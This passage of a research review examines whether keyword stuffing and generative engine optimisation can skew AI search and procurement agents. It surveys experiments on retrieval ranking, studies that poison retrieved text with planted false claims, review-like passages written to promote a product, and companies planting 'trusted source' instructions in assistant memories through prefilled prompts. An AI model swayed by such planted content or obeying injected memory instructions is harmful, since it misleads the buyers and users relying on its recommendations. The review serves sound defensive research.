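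They therefore propose a calibration test for the whole collection. The operator picks sample questions, has a person or a language model mark the relevant documents, and switches the remedy on only if it improves the ranking. To estimate how reliable the test is, they drew 2,000 random samples from their own results. With 30 questions, the test correctly kept the remedy off in at least 99% of samples from each public collection, and the equal mix off in at least 95%. With four of the eight themes, it correctly switched both on in every sample.

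The perfect result for the themes carries little information because both versions had improved the answer's rank in all eight, so every possible sample had to show an improvement. A real collection could also contain both kinds of question, and no single setting suits both. A supplier that stuffs its answer to one important question could go unnoticed if the 30 sample questions are about other things. Using a language model to mark the relevant documents also introduces the weaknesses of model judges.

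### When matching words are good evidence

Matching words help most when the person asking and the author naturally use the same terms. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) measures how often BM25 and a language model, Gemma-4-26B, rank the correct supporting passage first for an answer. In the half of cases where the answer and passage shared the most words, both were right 88.6% of the time. In the quarter where they shared the fewest, BM25 was right 29.9% of the time and Gemma 52.9%.

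BM25 can do badly on questions that people ask in their own words. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), it ranks a correct chunk first for only 22.7% of the human-written questions in QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. But BM25 consistently outperforms embedding models built on language models in *SAGE* (2026), a research-agent benchmark whose documents average about 13,000 tokens. One suggested explanation is that the evidence is scattered through these long documents, which makes embedding models less effective if they encode only a limited window of text.

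Matching words can identify a passage's topic but not what the passage claims about it. "We guarantee delivery in nine days" and "we do not guarantee delivery in nine days" contain nearly the same words, so a word counter can barely distinguish them. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* reports a similar overlap in SciFact, where abstracts that support a claim share almost the same proportion of words with it (0.064) as abstracts that refute it (0.055).

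Trained models have a related problem. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) reports that, for a set of medical questions, a reranker placed negated and contradictory passages within roughly the top tenth of the list on average. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested eight embedding models in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* and found that the models gave higher scores to passages naming the answer they treated as likely, even when the passage said something else about it. That bias doesn't come from repetition, but it can also raise the rank of a passage that doesn't answer the question.

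Results also depend on the makeup of the collection. SciFact has only about 5,000 abstracts, and few of them will share a claim's specific terms. According to *Scientific Fact-Checking* (2023), a survey of the field, the final accuracy score of a system using BM25 and a reranker fell by at least 15 points when researchers expanded the collection to 500,000 documents. A folder of bids may be small, but its documents all cover the same topics in similar language. *RARE* (2026) tests search on financial, legal and patent documents, which overlap heavily. Embedding models led BM25 by 28 percentage points on general Wikipedia text, but by only 8 on finance and 12 on law. Embedding search therefore seems to lose much of its advantage in the kind of collection a procurement agent would search.

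Better training may reduce the dependence on shared words. In all 24 comparisons in *RATIO* (2026), a benchmark for searching scientific literature, an embedding model trained for the task returned texts that shared fewer words with the query than those returned by the untrained version. In *What the Query Remembers* (2026), a study of search in classical Arabic poetry, more capable embedding models depended less on word overlap in one collection, but the pattern rests on nine models and did not appear in a second collection. Neither study tested its models on keyword-stuffed text. ReasonIR-8B, the largest model that Fayyaz and colleagues tested, still scored the foil above the answer for 92% of questions.

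## Experiments that follow the effect through to the recommendation

A document that climbs the ranking still has to win the comparison with everything else the agent reads. If the agent recommends only options it has read about, then for any one supplier

chance of recommendation = chance of being retrieved × chance of being preferred once read

Keyword stuffing is meant to get a page retrieved, but it may also change how likely the agent is to recommend the page once it is retrieved. A language model might use a repetitive page less because it is badly written, or more because it looks relevant. Retrieval and recommendation also interact, since a supplier whose pages fill the top-k results has fewer rivals to compete with.

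Most experiments test only one of the factors. Many give the model a fixed set of documents and record which ones it chooses. Stuffing can appear useless in such a test even if it determines which documents a real system fetches.

### Keyword stuffing in generated answers

The main evidence that keyword stuffing doesn't work comes from *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the term generative engine optimization. The researchers tested nine ways of rewriting a web page, including keyword stuffing. For each of about 1,000 questions, they took the text of Google's top five results and had GPT-3.5 write an answer that cited them. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it, and generated the answer again.

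Their main measure is the share of the answer that cites the page, with more weight on early sentences:

share = sum over sentences citing the page of (words × e^(−position / number of sentences)) / words in the whole answer

In a four-sentence answer, with positions numbered from 1, the first sentence has a weight of 0.78 and the last 0.37. They scaled the shares of all the cited pages to add up to 100%. As a second measure, GPT-3.5 graded each citation on seven aspects, such as relevance, influence on the answer and how likely a user would be to click on it. They repeated the test on Perplexity, a commercial AI search tool.

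| Change to the page | Share of answer | Graded impression | Share of answer (Perplexity) | Graded impression (Perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.3 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| Keyword stuffing | 17.7 | 20.2 | 21.9 | 28.1 |
| Added statistics | 25.2 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
| Added quotations | 27.2 | 24.7 | 29.1 | 32.1 |

Stuffing reduced the page's share of the answer by 8% in the main test and 9% on Perplexity, while adding quotations raised it by 41% and 21%. However, the graded impression of stuffed pages rose by 5% in the main test and 14% on Perplexity. Aggarwal and colleagues class stuffing as a method that doesn't perform, and in discussing Perplexity they mention only the decline. The share of the answer is the more reliable measure, because an old model graded the impressions, but the results are still more mixed than the paper's summary of them.

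The larger problem is that the search had already fetched all five pages. The unaltered page's share was 19.3%, close to the 20% it would get if the five pages shared the answer equally. A page that Google had ranked fiftieth would have had a share of zero. The experiment could detect whether stuffing harms a page the model is already reading, but not whether it would bring the fiftieth-ranked page into the top five, which is the benefit stuffers want.

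As a rough calculation, suppose an ordinary page reaches the top five for 40% of questions. Its share of an answer when retrieved is 19.3%, so its expected share is 0.40 × 19.3%, or 7.7%. A stuffed version, with a share of 17.7% when retrieved, breaks even if it reaches the top five for 43.6% of questions, an increase of 3.6 percentage points. Tamber and Lin found larger gains than this when they repeated keywords in random passages. These figures come from different systems and can't simply be multiplied together, but they suggest that stuffing could easily gain more at retrieval than the 8% it loses at the reading step.

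The successful methods also changed the pages' content. In one of the paper's examples, the rewrite credits a figure on Swiss chocolate consumption to a named survey organisation. In another, it adds a claim that the use of robots rose by 70%. A language model wrote these additions, so they may be false. The comparison therefore shows only that models gave more space to pages that looked well supported than to repetitive ones, whether or not the support was real.

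Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once, but they report no results for stuffing. When they added citations to sources on every page, the fifth-ranked page's share of the answer rose by 115% and the first-ranked page's fell by 30%. Adding citations mostly shifted share from one page to another, much as stuffing by all three suppliers did in the worked example.

Later researchers kept the design. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes using a fixed set of retrieved documents as the standard way to compare optimisation methods. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) includes keyword stuffing as a baseline, uses the same visibility measures, and adds a measure of how useful the answer is. The finding that stuffing doesn't help visibility is therefore best read as a result about the second factor,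 obtained mainly with a 2023 model.

### Relevance and persuasion

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, also studied the second factor. They gave language models controversial questions along with real web pages that argued for opposite answers, and examined which pages the models followed. The models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

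This result need not contradict the results for quotations and statistics, because the two studies measure different things. A model can devote many words to a page full of quotations and still give the answer that another page supports. Wan, Wallace and Klein's result also doesn't show whether stuffing helps at this step. Stuffing could raise both factors if repeating the question's words makes a page seem more relevant to a model, but a page can also be relevant because it addresses the question directly.

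Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they used models that have since been superseded and neither examined whether users ended up with worse choices. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined this with newer models.

### Flawed products in a recommendation agent

The researchers wrote 600 shopping requests in six categories, from baby monitors to meeting transcription software. A request typically combined firm requirements, such as a compartment for a 16-inch laptop, with softer preferences, such as comfort. ChatGPT's shopping tool found about 20 candidate products for each request and collected web pages about them. GPT-5.5 then labelled which requirements each product met, but the agents under test never saw these labels.

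For each request, Wen and colleagues chose three products at random from those that were not correct answers. Of these 1,800 targets, 97.4% failed at least one firm requirement. They then wrote a ten-line seller's page for each target. The truthful version included the product's decisive flaw, such as a feature the buyer needs being unavailable on the cheapest plan. In the other versions, they altered some of the ten lines and left the agent's remaining documents unchanged. The agent read 22 documents, and its prompt included a warning not to take vague marketing language as proof that a product met a requirement.

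They tested seven techniques separately and in many combinations. The technique closest to keyword stuffing makes the product more prominent by repeating words from the question, using emphatic headings and formatting text as an answer. Eight "realistic" combinations imitate pages that a seller might publish, such as a buyer's guide that hides who wrote it. The table shows how often the flawed product reached the agent's top three.

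| Model | Truthful page | Prominence only | Realistic combinations (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 62.5% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 72.8% | 78.3% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% | 85.6% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6% | 70.9% | 72.6% |

The ten-line format doesn't explain the increase. With Gemma, the target reached the top three about as often with the truthful page as with the original web page (3.4% against 3.2%), and total document length was nearly the same in every condition.

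The harm was greatest for first place. Gemma's top recommendation broke a firm requirement in 16.9% of cases with truthful pages and in 75.6% with the realistic combinations. At least one correct product still appeared in Gemma's top three almost as often as before (67.9%, down from 71.2%). The flawed product mostly displaced other unsuitable products, but it often took first place. A buyer who studied all three suggestions would usually still see a good one, but an agent that places the order itself would buy the wrong product more often.

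#### How close is this to keyword stuffing?

Prominence was the most effective single technique on three of the four models. It did better than falsely claiming that the product met the requirement. The false claim brought the target into Qwen's top three 66.0% of the time and into Gemma's 44.8% of the time. Because prominence leaves the line admitting the flaw in place, this looks like strong evidence that presentation alone can change a recommendation.

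But the prominent lines appear to contain claims as well. In four of the paper's six sample outputs, Gemma justifies its first choice by citing lines that present the product as a leading match or a good fit for the buyer. Prominence is the only technique that all four rewrites share. Since the products failed a firm requirement, calling them a good fit is misleading at best. So the experiment can't separate the effect of repeating the buyer's words from that of asserting that the product suits the buyer.

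In one of these samples, the buyer wanted a baby monitor with local video viewing and no mandatory cloud connection. When the seller's page was truthful, Gemma noted that the target monitor needed the cloud and ranked it fifteenth. After a rewrite added prominent lines and talk of the product's popularity, Gemma flagged the page as seller-controlled but still ranked the monitor first and called it a practical fit. The rewritten page kept the caveat, and another document in the packet still contradicted the seller.

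DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed a similar weakness on a larger scale. It often cited the evidence against the target product but recommended the product anyway. Low decisive-fact recall reveals a problem with the first factor, but a model with perfect recall can still make the wrong recommendation because of a problem with the second.

The labels aren't perfect. In an audit of 60 requests, two people agreed on whether a product met a requirement in only 77% of cases. Some targets may have been better than their labels indicate. But the truthful and altered versions used the same targets, so labelling errors can't explain why a product's chance of reaching the top three rose from 3% to 80%.

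### From retrieval order to output order

In the experiments described so far, the altered page was always among the documents. Wen and colleagues also approximated a gain in rank by moving the same page to different positions in the packet, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the realistic combinations. The flawed product reached the top three in 75.9% of cases when its page came first, 61.2% when it was in the middle and 58.4% when it was last.

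Since the text was the same in each case, position alone made a difference of up to 17.5 percentage points. In a system that passes chunks to the model in order of similarity, a stuffed document that ranks first could therefore benefit both from getting into the top-k and from getting the best position there. However, the test used pages that were already persuasive, so position might help a merely repetitive page less.

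They also varied the number of documents. With only five, the flawed product reached the top three in 99.3% of cases. This is probably because five documents can't cover 20 products in much detail, so most rivals had little or no text to support them. A truthful page might also do well in such a small set. The result fits the worked supplier comparison, in which the agent could judge only the supplier whose delivery rate it had read.

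Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, studied retrieval order in product search. They collected ten Amazon search results for each of 3,000 products in 15 categories and asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3 to rank them. They then tried to promote the tenth product. It never reached the models' top five without changes, because the models largely kept Amazon's order.

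This suggests that whoever controls the search ranking strongly influences the recommendation. It doesn't prove that the models blindly copied the order, because Amazon's tenth result may also have been the poorest match, which a careful model would rank low too. The position test in *SafeGEO* is better evidence on this point, because the page stayed the same while its position changed.

Jin and colleagues then added text to the tenth product's description in three ways. The first used a smaller model to find a string of characters that raised the product's rank. In the other two, a language model drafted a passage, the researchers added it to the description and checked the new ranking, and a model revised the passage until the ranking was close enough to the one they wanted. One of these two methods used passages that gave reasons for preferring the product, and the other used passages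 that resembled a customer's review comparing it with alternatives.

With the best method for each case, the tenth product reached the top five in 91.4% of trials, the top three in 86.6% and first place in 80.3%. The character strings were much weaker than the review-like passages. For example, with GPT-4o and beauty products, the strings moved the tenth item to first place in 37% of trials, compared with 85% for the reviews. The strings were also easy to spot because they were far less predictable to a language model than ordinary prose, while the reviews read almost like normal text.

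These effects are large, but they are weak evidence about keyword stuffing. A review that describes a purchase nobody made adds a false claim, and an argument for choosing the product adds content that the original description lacked. The experiment does show that a model that normally follows the search order can choose a poorly ranked document when that document offers an apparent reason to do so.

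### When only the embedding model changes

The experiments above changed a document and held retrieval fixed. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, instead changed the embedding model and kept the documents and the language model fixed, so any change in the answers had to come through retrieval. They studied gender and political bias, but their design comes closer than the others to isolating the first factor.

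They chose questions on which a system could lean either way without making a factual error. For example, one could correctly name either a man or a woman when asked for a famous athlete known for breaking records. For political questions, such as how a higher minimum wage affects workers and businesses, the model chose between a liberal and a conservative statement. They defined bias as

bias = share of texts favouring the first group − share favouring the second

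so that 0 means balance and 1 or −1 means that every text favours the same side. They applied this definition both to the document that the search retrieved and to the final answer.

The researchers trained many versions of a small embedding model, called GTE-base, to lean to different degrees. They selected 20 versions for each topic and combined them with six language models of between 7 and 405 billion parameters. Each system read only the top-ranked document. Kim and colleagues found that a straight line described the relationship well:

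bias of the answer = s × bias of the retrieved documents + the language model's own bias + noise

The sensitivity s measures how much of a shift in retrieval carries over into the language model's answers. It is 0 if none of the shift carries over and 1 if all of it does.

As an invented example, suppose a buyer asks many questions on which two suppliers are equally good, and each supplier's document ranks first half the time. Supplier C then repeats the buyer's words in its document until the document ranks first for 70% of the questions. The bias of the retrieved documents rises from 0 to 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. If s is 0.5 and the language model has no bias of its own, the bias of the answers rises to 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. The agent would then favour C in 60% of its answers and its rival in 40%.

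The embedding model's influence on answers varied with the language model and the topic. Answers about people followed the embedding model more closely than answers about politics did. Even the largest language model, Llama 3.1 405B, was affected. Its political bias was −0.81 (strongly liberal) without any documents and −0.47 with a document retrieved by the original embedding model. For gender, an embedding model with only 109 million parameters could offset this language model's bias.

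A supplier comparison could be even more sensitive to what the agent retrieves, because language models have no prior knowledge of a confidential bid, whereas the models in these experiments had learned about famous athletes and the minimum wage in training. But an agent that reads five chunks sees more than one side more often than a system that reads a single document, which could make it less sensitive. The experiments don't show which difference matters more. They also didn't include keyword stuffing, so they show that a shift in retrieval affects the answer, but not how large a shift repeated words would cause.

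### One text for the search, another for the answer

Attacks that plant false facts can handle retrieval and the model's answer separately. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) built each malicious text from two parts, one to get the text retrieved and one to make the language model give a chosen wrong answer. When they had no access to the retriever, they used the question itself as the first part. With five such texts per question in a collection of millions, they got the chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time.

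The first part is a very compact form of keyword stuffing, and it works because the attacker knows the question. But the answer changed because the second part contained a false statement. The attack therefore confirms that repeating a question can get a text to the model, but it doesn't test what happens when the rest of the text is true.

A supplier could write the second part without lying, as an ordinary sales pitch or a true account that leaves out a weakness. In *SafeGEO*, leaving out the caveat was enough on its own to put the flawed product in Gemma's top three 68.9% of the time. A bidder that opened each section with the buyer's question and followed it with carefully selected, favourable facts would be using the same two-part structure, and much of the result would look like a normal response to a questionnaire.

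### Which experiments hold the facts fixed?

An experiment that tests objectivity has to repeat the question's words without adding a claim and let the altered document compete for retrieval, but none of these experiments does both.

| Study | Step tested | What the researchers changed | Facts held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues, stuffing only | Preferred once read | Query keywords in one page | Mostly, but the rewrite may add content |
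| Wan, Wallace and Klein | Preferred once read | Which pages the model reads, and features of the pages | Not across pages |
| Wen and colleagues, prominence only | Preferred once read | Repetition, formatting and apparent claims of good fit | No, though the caveat stays |
| Jin and colleagues | Preferred once read | Added strings, arguments or reviews | No, for the arguments and reviews |
| Kim and colleagues | Retrieved, then carried into the answer | The embedding model | Yes |
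| Zou and colleagues | Both | The question plus a false answer | No |

The closest test of wording alone at the reading step is still the old one with GPT-3.5, in which stuffing slightly reduced a page's share of the answer. *SafeGEO* reports an increase with newer models that is far larger than that reduction, but the apparent claims of good fit may explain much of it. So there is little evidence that a language model prefers a supplier merely because its document repeats the question. Researchers could settle this by rerunning the prominence test with lines that repeat the buyer's terms but make no claim about the product.

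The case that stuffing harms objectivity depends more on the first factor. Tamber and Lin found gains in rank, Fayyaz and colleagues found losses in accuracy, and Kim and colleagues found shifts in bias. Each result supports one step between stuffing and the recommendation, but the results come from different systems, and the effect could shrink at each step. If stuffing changes the top five documents in a fifth of cases, and the missing document would have changed the recommendation in half of those, stuffing changes only a tenth of recommendations.

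#### Supplier selection

None of these studies tests supplier selection directly. The meeting transcription cases in *SafeGEO* come closest. In one, a small software company wants a product with a security certification, a single login for all its staff on the cheapest paid plan, and a promise that the vendor won't train models on its recordings. A purchasing department could put the same requirements in a supplier questionnaire.

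Qwen and Gemma did especially badly on transcription software. Across all 22 kinds of rewrite, the flawed product reached Qwen's top three in 89.9% of the transcription cases and 27.7% of the air purifier cases. Part of this gap existed before the rewrites, since the transcription products already reached the top three about 22% of the time with truthful pages. With Gemma, the rewrites raised the top-three rate by 78.7 percentage points for transcription software and 23.5 for backpacks. Devstral's increase, by contrast, was smallest for transcription software. One possible reason for the poor results is that business software often has a required feature on one plan but not another, which makes a general claim of good fit harder to check than a backpack's dimensions.

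Real bids differ from these cases in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. They are longer, so a stuffed bid can supply many chunks. But bidders answer the same questions in the same order, which makes it easier to look up each bidder's answer separately. A buyer may also ask for evidence or check references before signing a contract.

A direct test would apply the wording test to bids whose facts are known, by repeating the questionnaire's terms in one bid and running the whole system. The tester could then repeat the run with the stuffed wording but keep the top-k documents retrieved for the original wording, so that changes in retrieval can't affect the result. Comparing the two runs would show how much of any change came from the bid being retrieved and how much from it being preferred.

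## Observations of AI search tools in use

Tests on working AI search tools cover every step from the user's question to the finished answer, while laboratory experiments usually test the steps separately. But outsiders can't see inside the tools or hold the rest of the web constant. When a tool repeats something odd, the cause could be keyword stuffing, a false claim planted on a page, a hidden instruction, or a lack of other pages on the subject, and all four can look alike to a user.

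### Traditional spam

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, tested whether spam that already works on Google also works on AI search tools. They searched Google for 11,800 terms, some trending and others related to illegal content, and collected the top 50 results for each. They used classifiers to help identify 1,602 pairs of a search term and a spam site, then chose 1,000 pairs, 200 for each of five spam techniques. These included keyword stuffing, link farms (networks of sites that link to one another to look important) and cloaking (showing search engines a different page from the one visitors see).

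The researchers entered each search term three times in nine tools: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Komo and five open-source programs. They then recorded the stage at which each spam site dropped out.

| Stage | How a spam site drops out | Share of remaining sites that drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the question | The tool doesn't search at all | 15.7% |
| Retrieval | The search results don't include the site | 98.2% |
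| Writing the answer | The tool retrieves the site but doesn't list it as a source | 85.2% |

About 0.22% of sites got through all three stages (0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148), so the tools stopped 99.78%. No keyword-stuffed site got through in any tool.

However, the stuffing in this sample was crude. A page counted as stuffed if it contained at least ten trending search terms and its site had at least 100 spam subpages. The trending terms were unrelated to the page's content. The sample wasn't designed to include pages where a supplier repeats terms relevant to a buyer's question.

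The 98.2% figure also reflects both spam filtering and ordinary competition between sites. The spam sites came from anywhere in Google's top 50, so a tool that reads only ten results could miss many of them without any spam filter. The study didn't compare them with ordinary sites from the same positions, so we can't tell how much of the figure is due to spam filtering.

The other two stages are even less relevant to a supplier comparison. ChatGPT didn't search for 75.8% of the terms, mostly because it treated them as statements instead of search requests. That would rarely happen when a buyer asks for a comparison of suppliers. When writing answers, the tools tended to drop pages that were illegal or off-topic, which a supplier's brochure is not.

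Chen and colleagues also found that tools often disrupt spam by rewriting the user's question before searching. When they ran the rewritten questions from five tools through Google, 98.16% no longer brought up the original spam site. Rewriting could protect against a page tuned to one exact phrase, but an author who can guess the rewritten questions could put those in the page too.

### Stuffing pages with predicted searches

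Chen and colleagues tested this possibility on 450 websites they built under a domain they controlled. Each site promoted a different invented brand of the same type of product. They left 50 sites unoptimised, used an old spam technique on another 50, and tried seven new techniques on the rest. For one of the new techniques, a language model predicted how a tool might rewrite a shopper's question, and the researchers added the predicted questions throughout the pages.

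They then asked each tool ten times to recommend a product using only sites on that domain. Of all the test sites that appeared, the table shows the percentage that were unoptimised and the percentage that were stuffed. If the techniques made no difference, each of the nine groups would have a share of about 11%.

| Tool | Unoptimised, retrieved | Stuffed, retrieved | Unoptimised, in the answer | Stuffed, in the answer |
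|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 7.3% | 19.8% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Komo | 8.3% | 24.0% | 2.4% | 26.8% |
| Open WebUI | 9.1% | 27.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Khoj | 12.4% | 16.3% | 15.3% | 16.5% |
| Storm | 13.9% | 23.7% | 14.0% | 16.3% |
| Perplexica | 20.3% | 7.6% | 19.4% | 0% |
| GPT Researcher | 0% | 21.7% | 0% | 24.3% |

Six of the seven tools retrieved the stuffed sites more often than the unoptimised ones. The added query text is the most plausible explanation. Planted claims are an unlikely one, since all the sites promoted invented brands. The numbers are small, though. Perplexity's retrieval percentages fit counts of 7 and 19 out of 96 appearances. There are no results for ChatGPT and Gemini, the two best-known tools, because they would not open the test sites.

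Shortening paragraphs usually worked better than keyword stuffing. Sites whose average paragraph length had been halved made up 28.1% of the test sites that Perplexity retrieved and 65.2% of those that GPT Researcher retrieved. This fits the bias toward short texts that Fayyaz and colleagues found in embedding models. A high rank alone isn't proof of keyword stuffing, because layout can have a similar effect.

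*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defences, cites the study as evidence that retrieval removes old-style spam while manipulation aimed at the answering model still works. But the new techniques had a much easier test than the old spam, because their pages competed only with one another, on a domain the tools had been told to search. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a keyword-stuffed page would be retrieved on the open web.

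### An invented hot-dog champion

In the best-known case from the open web, BBC reporter Thomas Germain got ChatGPT and Google's AI to repeat the false claim that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist (*I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, 2026). He told Scientific American that he wrote one article on his personal website, which gets little traffic (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*). The article cited the results of an invented contest in South Dakota.

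Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not. Lily Ray, who quotes these results in Search Engine Journal, had tried to influence AI answers in her own test and wondered whether the many links to her site had helped. Germain's result suggests that a site can influence AI answers without much of a reputation when the topic is obscure enough.

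The cause here was a planted claim on a topic with few competing sources. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that the topic is easy to dominate because Google's data show virtually no searches for it, and Ray also notes that hardly anyone would search for it. The planted article's title, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", closely matched the question, which probably helped the tools find the page. But the page had almost no competitors, so it didn't need to repeat the words.

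A supplier comparison could have the same weakness if only one bid addresses an unusual requirement. The agent's only source on that requirement would then be a company that wants the contract.

### A made-up concept, an opinion and a made-up product

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested more systematically how competition from existing pages affects the result. They chose three topics: an invented concept, an opinion on a widely discussed subject, and an invented product. For each topic, they published an article on nine platforms, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. The articles contained distinctive phrases or figures that would show whether a tool had used the text.

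They then asked ten AI search tools five questions per topic every day for a week in April 2026. Six of the tools were Chinese, and the others were ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity. In the table, "later answers" are those a tool gave from the day it first cited an article on the topic.

| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Later answers citing an article | Later answers containing a marker |
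|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Made-up product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The last two columns overstate the effect because they leave out tools that never cited an article. Of all 1,004 answers collected during the week, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% contained a marker. If the answers were split evenly between the topics, about 39% of those on the concept cited an article, compared with 9% on the product and 5% on the opinion.

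For a buyer, the product is the most relevant topic. Like the concept, it was fictitious, so there were no other pages about it. But other products could still compete as answers, because the questions asked what suited a particular situation, how options compared and whether to buy. This suggests that a planted page, even if it is the only one about its product, has the most influence when the question has few other answers. Even when the tools cited a page about the product, they rarely repeated its distinctive claims.

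Liu and colleagues' study mainly concerns planted claims and scarce sources. Repeated keywords may have contributed, because every article followed a template with at least four subheadings and a question-and-answer section. It also required at least three signs of authority, such as statistics or quotations, which raised a page's visibility in the laboratory GEO tests. The researchers didn't publish a plain version for comparison, so we can't separate these features' effects.

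#### Where the articles appeared

The choice of website made a large difference. In a separate measurement, Liu and colleagues asked the ten tools 120 questions and collected 17,211 citations. Each tool's 20 most-cited websites accounted for 20.5% to 70.8% of its citations. Many of these sites accept posts from ordinary users. The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 such platforms, and found low or medium barriers to both on 15 of them.

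The researchers then compared matching articles on frequently and rarely cited platforms. Those on the frequently cited platforms appeared in answers sooner. Publishing the same message many times on rarely cited platforms didn't make up for the difference. The best result there took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site earned no citations within a week.

This seems to conflict with Germain's success on his personal site. His site may already have been in the search engines' indexes, and his question had almost no other answers. Either factor could explain the different results, but neither test separates their effects.

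An AI search tool's citations can be biased even if nobody has manipulated a page. Wenxin, Baidu's AI search tool, gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's own websites, 13.7 times those sites' share in the other tools.

Liu and colleagues also paid a GEO company $14 to promote an invented research topic. The company published 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes, and one AI search tool cited a post within an hour. The tool's answer contained markers that hadn't appeared in any answer before the purchase. Such services can therefore work, but one purchase isn't enough to estimate how often they do.

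#### Creating the demand for a page

An invented concept helps a manipulator only if people ask about it. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) examines this problem for data voids, subjects for which a search finds little or no reliable material. In one scenario, a manipulator exposes people to a made-up term, such as "Algorithmic Sanctuary Zones", so that they use it in their questions. In another, the manipulator attaches an invented detail to a real event, such as an air show, and spreads that detail at the event or on social media.

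A supplier could try something similar by coining a name for an ordinary feature and persuading the buyer to use that name in its questionnaire. The supplier's documents would then match the question far better than its rivals' would, even without repeating the name. This is speculative, and none of these studies tested it.

### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memories. Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct attempts from 31 companies (the report's summary gives the number as "over 50"). The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services.

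Many assistants can store facts and preferences for later conversations. In the cases that Microsoft found, a company offered readers a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stored that instruction, it could favour the company weeks later, when the reader asked about something else.

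These cases are a form of prompt injection, because a hidden instruction causes them. Keyword stuffing changes a document's rank for anyone whose question matches it, whereas a planted memory affects only the user who clicked. The memory can influence an answer even if none of the company's documents is in the top-k results. Microsoft advises security teams to look for links that send assistants requests containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". That search would not find a keyword-stuffed brochure, because stuffing gives the assistant no instructions.

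But the commercial motive is the same. Every case that Microsoft found involved a real business, not a hacker or scammer, and free tools for creating the buttons are marketed as a way to improve visibility in language models. This is good evidence that some ordinary companies will try covert methods to get an AI assistant to recommend them. A bidder may find it easier to justify repeating the buyer's words than planting a secret instruction.

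Microsoft counted attempts but did not count how many succeeded. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours reported earlier. The count covers only links in the email traffic Microsoft reviewed, so it doesn't indicate how common the practice is overall.

### Google's rules and the limits of enforcement

Google's spam policy bans both keyword stuffing and attempts to manipulate its AI answers. Chen and colleagues' data provide a rough outside check on Google's ordinary search results. They ran 11,800 searches and collected up to 50 results from each, or at most 590,000 in total. (The paper's figure of over 500 million collected websites doesn't fit these numbers.) The 1,602 spam cases they identified are about 0.3% of that maximum. This is consistent with Google keeping most crude spam out of its top 50, but the study's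 classifiers would have missed a relevant page that repeated its main terms too often.

Subtler manipulation is harder to police. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on why rules against manipulation are difficult to enforce at the source. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) suggests one reason manipulation is hard to distinguish from legitimate content. Its experiments support Wan, Wallace and Klein's finding that language models are most convinced by text that closely matches the user's question.

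If many people ask for the best and cheapest smartphone, a language model is likely to recommend a shop that claims to sell the best and cheapest smartphones, even if the claim is false. But ordinary search optimisation treats matching the customer's words as good practice, so a reviewer can't penalise the match by itself. The reviewer may have to check whether the claim is true, which takes much more work than counting words.

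Li and colleagues raise a similar problem with documents rewritten to attract citations. These documents can keep all their original facts, and the statistics and references that make them attractive also appear in good pages, so a rule against those features would penalise many honest authors.

Liu and colleagues found that ordinary users could publish on six to ten of each AI search tool's ten most-cited websites. The company that runs a tool can stop it from citing a post, but a different company usually decides who may publish the post and whether it stays online. If one company demotes the post in its tool, other tools may still cite it.

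### Why a private collection may be more exposed

Besides the words on a page, a web search engine can check which other sites link to the page, how long the site has existed, and whether the same owner has produced spam before. These signals are imperfect, but they make it harder for an unknown page to rank highly on wording alone.

Bids in a folder of supplier bids don't link to one another, and each supplier uploads its own. The folder may not record whether a supplier's earlier claims turned out to be true, and a basic similarity search wouldn't use that information anyway. The ranking then depends almost entirely on text that the suppliers wrote.

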